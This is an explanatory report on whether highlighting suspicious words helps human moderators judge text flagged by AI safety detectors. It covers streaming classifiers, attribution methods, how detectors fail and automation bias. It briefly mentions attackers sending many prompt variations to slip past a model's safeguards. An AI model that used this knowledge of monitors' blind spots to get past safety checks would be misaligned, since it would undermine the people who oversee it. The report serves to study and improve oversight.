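# Do Highlighted Words Help Human Moderators Judge Flagged Text Correctly?

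## Flagged text and the moderator's decision

Content moderation is the work of finding and acting on material that breaks an online service's rules. Software scans what users write and flags a small share of it, and human moderators then decide whether the software was right. Social networks have long done this, and companies that run AI chatbots now do much the same with users' messages and the chatbots' answers. Some review tools also highlight the words that led the software to flag the text. Highlighting could help moderators judge the text by pointing them to the part that matters, but it could also simply persuade them that the software had good reason to flag it.

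### From prompt to queue

A prompt is the text a user sends to an AI system. Suppose someone sends a chatbot this prompt: "My brother-in-law is coming on Saturday and this year I want to destroy him. What can I put in the chilli that he won't see coming?"

The prompt first goes through a detector, a model that scores text for a problem such as abuse, misuse or factual error. The detector processes the prompt as a series of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes and generates; "chilli" might be one token or two. It then computes a score for the whole prompt, say 0.83 on a scale where 0 means harmless and 1 means almost certainly a threat. This is above the threshold of 0.70 that the company set in advance, so the detector flags the prompt, which means it puts the prompt in a queue for a person to review.

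Real systems often use more than a single number. On its Azure OpenAI service, Microsoft runs classifiers (detectors that sort text into categories) that assign a type of harm and a severity level. A second component then checks how often a customer's traffic triggers them and whether the pattern looks deliberate. For GPT-5, OpenAI sorts requests by risk threshold. An organisation that repeatedly hits the high thresholds gets a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model.

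A reviewer is any person who judges a text, with or without machine help, and a moderator is a reviewer who applies a platform's or AI provider's policy. When a moderator opens the chilli prompt in the queue, the words "destroy him", "put in the chilli" and "won't see coming" are red. This is a suspicion highlight, which colours the tokens that the detector scores as most problematic, using one of several methods for scoring single tokens. If the red were darker for higher scores, the display would be a heatmap.

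The moderator must now uphold or overturn the flag. On its own, the prompt could pass for a plan to poison a relative, but two messages earlier the user explained that the family holds a chilli contest every summer and that the brother-in-law has won the last three. That message isn't highlighted, because nothing in it looks like a threat, but it shows that the user is after a secret ingredient and the flag is wrong. A moderator who scrolls up from the red words will overturn the flag, while one who stops at them will probably uphold it.

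### The four outcomes, and the cases that never arrive

A flag is correct if it marks a real problem and wrong otherwise. The moderator can uphold or overturn either kind, so each review has one of four outcomes.

| | Moderator upholds | Moderator overturns |
|---|---|---|
| **Right flag** | The company acts on a real violation | A real violation goes without a response |
| **Wrong flag** | An innocent user gets a warning or a ban | The company clears an innocent user |

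The two errors cause different harm. A moderator who upholds the chilli flag may cause a harmless user to lose an account. OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts after what it calls a bannable offence, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The user can appeal. A moderator who overturns a correct flag on a real threat leaves a possible victim exposed, and nobody is likely to appeal.

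The table omits violations that the detector misses. If 200 of 100,000 prompts break the policy and the detector flags 500, the moderator's queue might hold 150 violations and 350 harmless prompts. The other 50 violations are among the 99,500 prompts that nobody opens, so even a perfect moderator with perfect highlights cannot catch them. Lowering the detector's threshold would add some of them to the queue, along with many more harmless prompts, so the threshold also affects the proportion of flags that are correct.

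Privacy rules reinforce this limit. At Microsoft, human reviewers can open prompts and answers only if the monitoring system has flagged them or they belong to a potentially abusive pattern of use. Some cases that automated detection misses reach reviewers through reports instead. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists reports from users and outside parties alongside automated detection. However, these reports may not include the detector scores needed to highlight words.

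### Inputs, outputs and the written policy

The chilli prompt is an input, written by a user. Detectors also score outputs, the answers that an AI system writes. A moderator judging an input mostly has to work out what the user wants, and the consequences fall on the user. The user's motive matters less when a reviewer judges whether an output is dangerous, offensive or false, and the remedy is usually a change to the system. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how its safety staff can work with the teams that train its models to adjust the training or the standing instructions when reviewers or detectors find harmful outputs.

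Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes two separate kinds of human review. In one, reviewers assess whether the chatbot's responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones. In the other, people review chats to deal with violations of Google's terms of service. The same exchange can pass one review and fail the other. For example, if a user asks for help with a poisoning and the chatbot refuses, only the user's request breaks the rules.

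Highlights probably also help with the two jobs in different ways. A threatening phrase in an input is itself part of the evidence. A false date in an answer looks like a true one, so highlighting it can show the reviewer where to check but doesn't provide the correct date.

In either job, a decision can only be judged correct against a standard, which for moderators is a written policy. Microsoft and Google's *Abuse monitoring* use almost the same wording to describe how employees "confirm or correct" the machine's classification according to predefined guidelines. A correct decision is therefore the one that the policy prescribes for the text in its full context. It may differ from the detector's classification and from the moderator's own feeling about whether the text is unpleasant. For example, the policy for a young children's chatbot might ban all joking about violence. The chilli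 flag would then be correct, even though the prompt, the score and the red words were unchanged.

Policies leave room for interpretation, and experienced moderators can disagree about a case. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), cites a collection of mostly implicit insults on which human judges reached only moderate agreement. Researchers testing highlights therefore have to decide which answers count as correct before they can count errors.

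### What AI providers publish about human review

OpenAI has published the fullest description of the moderator's task at an AI company. Its automated tools include classifiers, language models that reason about a text before judging it, blocklists, and matching against known harmful files. When these flag an account or conversation, trained staff assess it together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can find a violation, pass the case on for more detailed review, or dismiss it as low risk. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further using structured criteria, and it notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance", and the chilli prompt is an example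 of this.

At Microsoft, an AI model reviews a sample of the flagged text by default. People take over in complex cases where the automated review falls below a confidence threshold, or when it is unavailable. If the model has already settled the easy cases, human moderators probably see mostly ambiguous ones, and we would learn little about how they judge those from an experiment that uses plainly abusive or plainly innocent posts.

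Other companies restrict who may read the text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* concerns its most capable models and business customers for whom it previously stored no data. By default, no employee can read these customers' retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Google Cloud exempts customers with a master agreement from human review in its standard abuse monitoring. Under one of its data arrangements, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs but excludes their content from human review unless the law requires it.

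The person who judges a flag may work for the customer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a scheme in which its automated systems look for serious misuse and send their flags straight to the customer's staff. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the purpose of human review as "confirming real misuse and clearing false positives" (wrong flags). A bank's security team would know things about the bank's work that no outside moderator knows, but it may know much less about how often the detector errs.

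None of these accounts describes highlighted words, and they contain very little about the review screen in general. Google mentions an internal "review management platform" without explaining what it displays. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can hold classifier outputs next to prompts and responses, so the company has scores it could show reviewers, but it does not say whether it does. Anthropic comes closest to describing what reviewers see. It has a model summarise individual interactions and then summarise the summaries, partly to make human review easier. It developed the method because some harms show up only across many interactions. For example, attackers sometimes send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets past a model's safeguards, and highlighting words in a single variation would not reveal the campaign.

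Companies that sell moderation software disclose more about their review screens than the AI providers do. In Stream's *Reviewing flagged content details*, a lesson for users of its product, the moderator sees the conversation around a flagged item, the type of harm, a severity level and a confidence score, and then confirms or overrides the automated action. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) evaluates five ways of combining a language model's output with human judgement, including filtering out clearly harmless material and pointing out the reviewer's possible mistakes. Highlighting is one of several aids, and public sources do not establish whether moderators at the large AI providers have it.

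### Better judgement or quicker agreement

Highlighting words in red may improve moderators' judgement, or it may only make them agree with the detector faster. It could improve judgement by helping a moderator quickly find the one sentence that matters in a long conversation, which leaves more attention for the context. But the highlighting marks only the evidence for the flag, so a moderator could look at the red words, find them suspicious as the detector did, and uphold the flag. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the general tendency to rely on a machine's cue instead of looking for evidence and judging it oneself.

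Both accounts predict faster decisions. If the average review falls from 30 seconds to 20, moderators may have found the decisive passage sooner or stopped reading sooner.

Average accuracy looks like a better test, but it can fail in the same way. Let *p* be the share of flags that are right, *h* the share of right flags that moderators uphold, and *f* the share of wrong flags that they uphold. The share of correct decisions is then

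accuracy = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*).

In a hypothetical queue of 100 flags, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and two groups of moderators start out equally good at judging them. Highlights help the first group judge the flags more accurately, but make the second group more likely to agree with the flags whether or not they are right.

| | Right flags upheld (of 80) | Wrong flags overturned (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
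|---|---|---|---|
| Either group, no highlights | 64 | 14 | 78 |
| First group, with highlights | 68 | 16 | 84 |
| Second group, with highlights | 76 | 8 | 84 |

Both groups improve from 78 to 84 correct decisions, so a company that tracked only accuracy and speed would judge them equally successful. But the first group now upholds 4 wrong flags, down from 6, while the second upholds 12. The second group makes more correct decisions overall only because most flags in this queue are right and it agrees with flags more often.

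If the same moderators reviewed a queue in which 40 flags were right and 60 were wrong, and upheld each kind at the same rates as before, they would get 74 decisions right without highlights. With highlights, the first group would rise to 82 and the second would fall to 62. These results differ from those for the earlier queue only because the share of correct flags has changed, and a company can change that share itself by moving the detector's threshold.

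To tell the two accounts apart, a study has to report results for right flags and wrong flags separately. It can then estimate both sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer tells right flags from wrong ones, and the criterion, which is the reviewer's general leaning towards upholding or overturning flags. The average mixes the two together. Sensitivity has gone up in the first group but barely changed in the second, where the effect of the highlights is almost entirely to make reviewers lean more towards upholding flags.

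## Where the highlights come from and how accurate they are

The detector in the chilli example gave the whole prompt a single score, 0.83. To highlight only some of the words, the software also needs a score for each token. There are four main ways to calculate token scores, and they measure different things.

| Source of the token scores | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Attribution | The detector's score depends heavily on this token |
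| A classifier on a model's internal state | The text looks harmful, or false, by the time it reaches this token |
| A model trained on passages that people marked | People would probably mark this passage |
| Token probabilities | The model that wrote the text was unsure what to write here |

All four can appear in the same shade of red on the screen, so a moderator who doesn't know which method the tool uses could easily mistake a word that the detector happened to react to for a word that breaks the policy.

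### Attribution

The simplest attribution method deletes a token and scores the text again. If *f*(*x*) is the detector's score for the text *x*, then the score of token *i* is

*sᵢ* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*).

Suppose deleting "destroy" lowers the chilli prompt's score from 0.83 to 0.58. The word then gets a value of 0.25 and is highlighted in red. If deleting "Saturday" lowers the score only to 0.82, that word gets 0.01 and is not highlighted.

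Deletion fails when a text contains two phrases and either one alone is enough to produce a high score. Suppose the prompt scores 0.10 without "destroy him" and "won't see coming", 0.75 with only one of them, and 0.83 with both. Deleting one phrase lowers the score by 0.08, so neither looks important, although deleting both lowers it by 0.73.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) deals with this by using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the tokens to the text one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the score when its turn comes:

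*φᵢ* = average over all orders of [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)],

where *S* is the set of tokens already in place. In the example, each phrase raises the score by 0.65 if it comes first and by 0.08 if it comes second. Its SHAP value is the average, 0.365, and the two values add up to the full rise of 0.73. The number of combinations doubles with every token and reaches about 67 million for the 26 words of the chilli prompt, so in practice the software estimates the average from a sample.

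Integrated gradients is a faster method for detectors whose inner workings are accessible. It builds on the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when the numbers that represent a token change slightly. A gradient on its own has the same weakness as deletion. Take a toy detector that adds up the threat values of two words and caps the score at 1. If both words have the value 1, the total is 2, so a small change to either leaves the score at 1 and both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients therefore follows a straight path from a blank text *x′* to the real one and adds up the gradients along the way:

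*IGᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*.

In the toy case, both gradients are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each word gets 0.5, and the two add up to the score of 1. A real token is represented by many numbers, and the software adds up the results for all of them.

All these methods run the detector on texts that nobody would write, with words missing or half faded out. A detector can behave oddly on such texts, and the attributions then partly reflect that behaviour.

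Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined which words SHAP and integrated gradients highlight when a detector is right and when it is wrong. They trained a detector of abusive language on comments from news websites and ran it on 4,000 new ones. It flagged 314, 196 correctly and 118 wrongly, and missed another 120 abusive comments. For correct flags, SHAP gave most of the weight to a few explicit insults, but for wrong ones it sometimes gave most of the weight to a single swear word or political term that wasn't abusive in context. One such comment was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "poor, deplorable masses".

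Integrated gradients spread the weight across more words, and the pattern was harder to understand. In one comment that the detector correctly classified as harmless, the word "to" had the third-highest weight.

If wrong flags tend to rest on one isolated word, a moderator could treat a lone red word as a sign that the flag may be wrong. But Dhara and Sheth used selected examples on which the detector was confident, and didn't count how often each pattern occurred. Their result is a reason to count the patterns in a full queue.

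### Classifiers on the model's internal state

At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which represents that token in the light of the text before it. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns this list into a score:

*sᵢ* = sigmoid(*w* · *hᵢ* + *b*).

Here *hᵢ* is the hidden state at token *i*, *w* is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of *w* and *hᵢ* and adding the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), converts any total *z* to a number between 0 and 1. With a hidden state of (1.5, −0.5), weights of (2, 1) and *b* = −0.5, the total is 2 and the score is 0.88. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries. A probe of this kind trained on false statements instead of harmful ones is called a hallucination probe, and it scores how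 likely it is that each token is part of something the model made up.

A word's score applies to the passage so far, because the hidden state carries information from earlier text. "Kill" can therefore get a low score in "the Python process I want to kill", but in "how do I kill a Python process" the harmless context comes after "kill" and can't lower its score.

Developers have built many such classifiers since 2025, mostly to stop a chatbot in the middle of a harmful answer. *Kelp* (2025) describes two of them. ShieldHead attaches a classifier to the hidden states of the model's last layer, and the Streaming Content Monitor is a linear probe on the same layer. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), adds a processing step and gives a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe. All of them produce a score at every token of an answer, which a heatmap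 requires. However, a system can stop an answer in time without identifying which words are harmful, and this affects how the classifiers are trained and tested.

To train Qwen3Guard-Stream, its developers had to find where each unsafe answer became unsafe. They cut the answer off after each token and had several language models continue it. They placed the boundary at the first token where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate AI judge also found the text up to that point unsafe. They labelled that token and every later one as unsafe. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would highlight everything from the boundary onwards, including a harmless closing sentence. For users' prompts, the developers trained the classifier only on the verdict at the final token, so it was not trained to mark "destroy him" within the chilli prompt.

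To train the Streaming Content Monitor, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, compiled about 29,000 prompts with answers and had a language model label each sentence of the answers as harmful or harmless. Within each harmful sentence, they then used a grammatical rule to label the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the other words as harmless. If "What can I put in the chilli that he won't see coming?" were labelled harmful, the rule would label "put", "chilli", "see" and "coming" as harmful words.

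Li and colleagues had first tried two subtler methods. One compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it gave to each word, and the other had GPT-4o-mini delete as few words as possible to make the text harmless. The researchers inspected the results of both and judged them unreliable. Detectors trained on the grammatical labels also classified whole answers best, but this tests how useful the labels are for training detectors and doesn't establish that the labelled words are the harmful ones.

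Most published accuracy figures for these systems have the same gap. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of real problems flagged) into one number between 0 and 1. The Streaming Content Monitor reached an F1 above 0.95 after reading 18% of an answer on average, but Li and colleagues calculated this only for judgments about whole answers. The tests in *NExT-Guard* (2026) likewise count an answer as unsafe if a streaming detector triggers anywhere in it. A detector that triggers on the wrong word in a harmful answer is therefore still counted as correct.

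In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions, so their detector waits for the end of each sentence. It caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. The 90.5% figure measures how early the detector flags an answer, so a flag in the first sentence counts as a success even if the harm begins in the second.

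The Qwen3Guard paper comes closer to testing whether highlights fall in the right place. It found that people agree poorly about which tokens are harmful, so it asked annotators to mark the first sentence in which an answer becomes unsafe or controversial, and discarded the answers on which they disagreed. In about 86% of the 813 remaining answers, the first token the classifier flagged fell inside that sentence. This is encouraging for a tool that points moderators to the right sentence, but the study did not test which words within the sentence should be highlighted or whether later tokens were flagged correctly, and it left out the disputed cases that moderators find hardest.

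Tests of *PGuard* (2026), another Alibaba detector, suggest that highlights would often be long. Some versions score each position separately, while others also carry a running memory of earlier positions. With one type of memory, the score stayed above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens in a row (two or three sentences) in about 93% of flagged texts, compared with 60% to 69% without memory. The versions with memory also flagged text more accurately, with higher average F1 scores, but their highlights would probably be less precise.

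Better training labels might help. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADTGuard* that a label for a whole answer doesn't show where the harm starts. Their method estimates labels for single tokens and refines them during training. It, too, aims to catch harm early.

### Models trained on marked passages

The direct way to show moderators the passage that matters is to have people mark such passages and train a model to imitate them. Translation tools that highlight probable errors can work this way too. The most relevant data set for chatbot prompts is *REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026), built from 6,011 prompts, about half of them safe.

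The marks in REMEDy cover phrases and can overlap. In "What are the instructions to create a deadly poison?", the phrase "create a deadly poison" is labeled "crime act", and "deadly poison" inside it is labeled "harmful instrument". Other labels identify the target of an action. Another label marks wording that looks dangerous but isn't, such as "kill the lights" or "best hacker movies".

Annotators marked the first 1,000 prompts by hand. A language model then proposed marks for the rest, and people corrected the labels and deleted bad marks. Passages the model overlooked may therefore have stayed unmarked, which would make the data set a somewhat lenient standard for judging other language models.

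To score a model, Piano and colleagues compared its marks with those in the data set. They divided the number of tokens in both marks by the number in at least one of them, and counted a result of 0.5 or more as a match. If the mark in the data set were "put in the chilli that he won't see coming" and the model's were only "put in the chilli", the overlap would be 4 words out of 9, or 0.44. The model's highlight would not count as a match, even though it would take a moderator to the right place.

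| Model | F1 for finding the passage | F1 for also naming the right category |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, trained on REMEDy | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, shown a few examples | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini, shown a few examples | 0.63 | 0.41 |

About one in six of the trained Gemma model's marks matched nothing in the data set, and the model missed about one in seven of the data set's passages. The two general models struggled mainly with wording that only looks dangerous. When leaving such wording unmarked also counted as correct, their scores for finding passages both rose to 0.79, and the trained model's rose to 0.88. The general models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

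The same kind of wording produces wrong flags, and training models with "harmless" marks on it seems to help. When Piano and colleagues retrained the models without these marks and tested them on harmless prompts that look unsafe, the share that Gemma2-9B correctly let through fell from 82% to 64%, though Mistral-7B's share fell by only one point. A review tool could show the marks in a second colour, so a moderator would see "kill the lights" in green. But the marks cover only the suspicious phrase. In the chilli case, the evidence that clears the user is two messages earlier, and REMEDy contains only single prompts.

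Piano and colleagues also tested how well the trained models find passages that people had marked in hate-speech posts from another data set, usually a word or short phrase. The best model found 70% of these passages under the usual matching rule, and 95% when an overlap of 0.1 was enough. Under the looser rule, a ten-word highlight counts as a match even if people had marked only one of those words, though such a highlight may still be good enough to direct a moderator's attention.

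### Token probabilities

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. When a chatbot's answer is under review, these probabilities offer a cheap way to colour it. One measure is the surprise of the chosen token,

*sᵢ* = −log *p*(token *i* | all earlier text),

and another is entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probabilities over the possible tokens *v*:

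*Hᵢ* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*).

If the model gives four surnames a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.39 (with natural logarithms). If it gives one surname 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is 0.06. The first case would be dark on a heatmap and the second almost white.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested such measures on answers from four older open models. Annotators had marked invented or contradictory passages in these answers as hallucinated. Accuracy here is the chance that a random hallucinated token scores higher than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Entropy's accuracy reached nearly 0.8 on the first token of a hallucinated passage, but every measure was only slightly above 0.5 on later tokens.

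A likely reason is that the model's uncertainty is greatest at the start of a hallucination. Suppose a chatbot invents an architect called Margaret Ellison. Its uncertainty may be high just before "Margaret", but once that name is in the text, the rest of the false sentence is quite predictable. The hallucinated passages were typically six to eight tokens long, so a heatmap of entropy would tend to colour the first word of an error and leave most of it pale. Even the signal at the first token varied widely between answers.

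The larger problem for moderators is that a model's uncertainty about a word doesn't show that the text breaks a rule. A model can write a working recipe for poison with high confidence and have low confidence in a harmless choice between "large" and "big". It can also be confidently wrong about a fact, which is one reason some products colour an answer according to whether search results support it. A language model can calculate how predictable the wording of a user's prompt is, but unusual wording is weak evidence of bad intent.

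### Faithful and plausible highlights

Researchers judge highlights by whether they are faithful and whether they are plausible. A highlight is faithful if it marks the words that drove the detector's score, and plausible if it marks the words that a person would accept as grounds for the flag. Researchers can test faithfulness by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the score falls further than it does when they delete the same number of other words. They can test plausibility by comparing the highlight with the words people marked or by asking people to rate it.

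Suppose the detector flagged the chilli prompt mainly because it had learned to treat any question about adding things to food as suspicious. A faithful highlight would mark "put in the chilli", and a moderator might then notice that the detector had very little evidence. A plausible highlight would also mark "destroy him", because people find those words threatening, and the flag would look better founded than it was. When a flag is correct, the two kinds of highlight will often mark the same words, since the text contains a real violation. They are more likely to differ when a flag is wrong, which is when the moderator most needs to see the detector's mistake.

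Attribution methods are designed to highlight the words that influenced the detector (faithfulness), although they may not succeed. Training a model on marked passages instead teaches it to produce highlights that seem reasonable to people (plausibility). If such a model runs separately from the detector, its highlights don't show why the detector flagged the text. The models trained on REMEDy give a verdict and mark passages in the same output, but nothing in their training guarantees that the verdict depends on those passages.

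Piano and colleagues had seven people rate the marks that their best model made on 100 malicious prompts. The marks averaged 2.89 out of 3 for what the paper calls faithfulness, but the raters judged whether the marks justified the verdict, which this report calls plausibility. The marks scored 2.94 out of 3 for making sense without the full prompt. All 100 prompts really were malicious, so the ratings don't show how convincing the marks would look on a harmless prompt flagged by mistake. Marks that make sense on their own could be a drawback in that case, because a moderator would have less reason to read the rest of the prompt.

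### How people read coloured words

Even a faithful heatmap is useful only if readers understand the colours as intended. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested this with 50 online workers. Each saw 150 short English sentences from reviews, with words in different shades of red, and was told that an AI model had judged whether the sentences were positive or negative. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. In fact, the researchers had assigned the colours at random. If longer words got systematically higher ratings than shorter words of the same shade, the colours could not be the cause.

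The shade had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people mostly read the heatmap as intended. But ratings also rose with word length, probably because a longer word makes a larger patch of colour, and then fell again beyond about eight letters. They also depended on how a word's shade ranked among the others in its sentence.

This last effect matters because software often scales the colours to the word scores in each text. If a tool always gives the highest-scoring word in a text the darkest red, a text that barely crossed the detector's threshold will look as alarming as one that scored 0.99.

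The workers' own opinions also affected their ratings. They rated words with a strong positive or negative meaning higher than neutral words highlighted in the same shade. One worker gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because it was hard to see why punctuation would matter. This is a particular problem for faithful highlights, because people seem inclined to discount colours that don't make sense to them. If a detector really did react to a full stop, a moderator should take that as a sign that the detector is faulty.

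Schuff and colleagues repeated the study twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and real integrated-gradients scores instead of random ones. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, but the effect of emotional meaning was significant only in the first, so it is less certain.

Colour on one word also changes how people judge the words beside it. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar study with sentences from Wikipedia and analysed the ratings of 100 people. With random colours, a dark word on the left tended to raise the rating of the word after it if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York". Otherwise, a dark neighbour on either side tended to lower the rating. With SHAP scores, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead.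 The exact rule is unsettled, but in both cases people did not judge each word on its own. This is an argument for colouring whole phrases, as models trained on REMEDy do.

These studies apply only partly to moderation, because the participants read single sentences, had no policy to follow and made no decision about the text. A moderator could misjudge how much "destroy" affected the detector's result and still judge the prompt correctly. But the studies do show that two people can look at the same heatmap and form different ideas of what the detector found.

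Some of the distortion is avoidable. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with small bar charts, word length no longer affected the ratings. They also adjusted the shades to cancel out predictable errors, which made ratings drift less over a session. But bars take up more room than colour, and moderators might find them harder to scan in a long conversation.

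## What theory predicts

A moderator who opens a flagged conversation has to find the passage that matters and then judge it. Highlights could help with both steps, but there are also good reasons to expect them to interfere.

### Why highlights might help

Moderators may not have time to search a whole conversation for the problem. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word conversation takes eight minutes to read. A moderator with one minute can read an eighth of it, and without highlights will probably read the beginning, even if the problem comes later. Good highlights let the moderator spend that minute on the suspicious passage and the messages around it.

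Chi, Gumbrecht and Hong (2007), in *Visual Foraging of Highlighted Text*, tracked readers' eyes and found that readers focused on the highlighted areas. Psychologists call this the von Restorff isolation effect, in which an item that stands out from its surroundings attracts attention.

Highlights can also expose a detector's mistake. If "kill" is the only red word in a question about stopping a Python process, the moderator can see at once that the detector reacted to a harmless technical term. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes how a user can dispute a model's decision using highlights, by objecting either that the highlighted words don't justify it or that the model ignored other words that matter. In the Python case, the red word is enough to make the first objection. The chilli case calls for the second, because the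 detector ignored the message about the family contest, and a moderator will discover this only by reading text that isn't red.

The message also has to be on the screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the cues a person needs are accessible from whether the person can notice them. Highlights help only with noticing. If the tool displays the flagged prompt without the earlier messages, highlighting cannot reveal the contest.

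### Why highlights might mislead

The more time moderators spend on highlighted words, the less they have for the rest of the text. According to *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (2024), which summarises the experiment by Chi and colleagues, highlighted areas draw attention whether or not they are important. A misplaced highlight should therefore distract a moderator about as much as a well-placed one helps. The same problem arises with marks on medical and security images.

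Moderators may also mistake the colour itself for evidence. The detector has flagged every text in a review queue, so nearly every text will have some red in it. The presence of red therefore can't help a moderator tell right flags from wrong ones, though the choice of highlighted words can. But a text with red phrases may well look more incriminating than the same text in black. The moderator already knows that the detector found the text suspicious, so treating the colour as a further reason to uphold the flag counts the same evidence twice.

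Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people also read a purpose into highlights. Some readers take them as a summary of everything important, which suggests that they can skip the rest. Others take them as evidence for the decision. The software may not guarantee that either reading is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg examined models that first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, which seems to make the highlights a complete account of the decision. They then trained another program to guess the model's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one model that classified film reviews, the program guessed correctly about 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model's design allowed it to use the positions, though this result doesn't prove that it did. Ordinary readers wouldn't think to check for this.

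### Automation bias

Most of the theory about people who follow machines too readily comes from aviation and industrial control. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Research on automation bias distinguishes two errors. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't point it out.

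*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes in detail what is evidently the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid gave no announcement six times and a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate.

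Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none. But because the aid was usually right, they responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events overall, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Someone who looked only at the total would have recommended the aid without seeing the new errors.

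These students believed the machine made more mistakes than it did. They estimated that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. So telling moderators that a detector makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check its output.

In moderation, upholding a wrong flag because of the red words is a commission error. Omission errors are less obvious. Suppose a detector flags a conversation and highlights the user's joke about murdering a friend at chess. Further down, in unhighlighted text, the user asks for help finding a former partner's secret address. A moderator who reads only the joke will overturn the flag and miss the real violation. Highlighting harmless words can therefore mislead a moderator, although in the Python case it exposed the detector's mistake.

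Unlike moderation, the flight task involved a joystick that needed constant attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and found that complacency, a failure to monitor a machine closely enough, occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. A moderator who reads one case at a time has no such second task, so the effect could be weaker, though a strict quota might bring some of it back.

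Skitka considers two reasons why people follow wrong advice. They may never look at the other information, or they may look at it and give it too little weight. Putting the message about the chilli contest next to the red words would help a moderator who wouldn't have scrolled up, but it would do little for one who reads the message and still trusts the detector more. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" (accepting machine advice when it is wrong) partly because it hides such differences. They point out that training, a popular remedy, doesn't address all the causes.

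A shortage of time and attention is one likely cause of overreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest that people may accept a model's output without proper checking when a task demands more than they can process. If so, highlights are riskiest in long conversations, where they also save the most searching.

### When a highlight makes checking cheaper

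Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation, such as highlighted words, improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the machine's answer, preferably with much less effort than working out the answer alone.

The clearest example is a maze. Someone asks an AI system whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the system answers yes and draws one. Finding a path may take a long time, but tracing the drawn one takes seconds. If the drawn path never crosses a wall, the answer is certainly right.

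Highlights often fail to save the reader from having to read the whole text. In another of the paper's examples, a model wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise near the beginning. The praise is real, so the highlights look convincing, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader has to read to the end to discover this.

Fok and Weld tested the argument against 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Another 21 results showed no such benefit, and in the remaining three it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed anything. This fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, so it is weaker support than a successful prediction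 would be.

If the argument holds for moderation, the value of highlights should depend on the rule. If a policy bans publishing private addresses, highlighting an address in red lets the moderator confirm most violations in seconds. If it bans threats, highlights show which words sound threatening, but the moderator still has to read the context to work out what the user meant. If an AI system's answer contains a false date, highlighting the relevant sentence in a trusted source would be more useful than highlighting the date. In Fok and Weld's example, a highlighted sentence in an encyclopedia settles a question about Einstein's birthplace.

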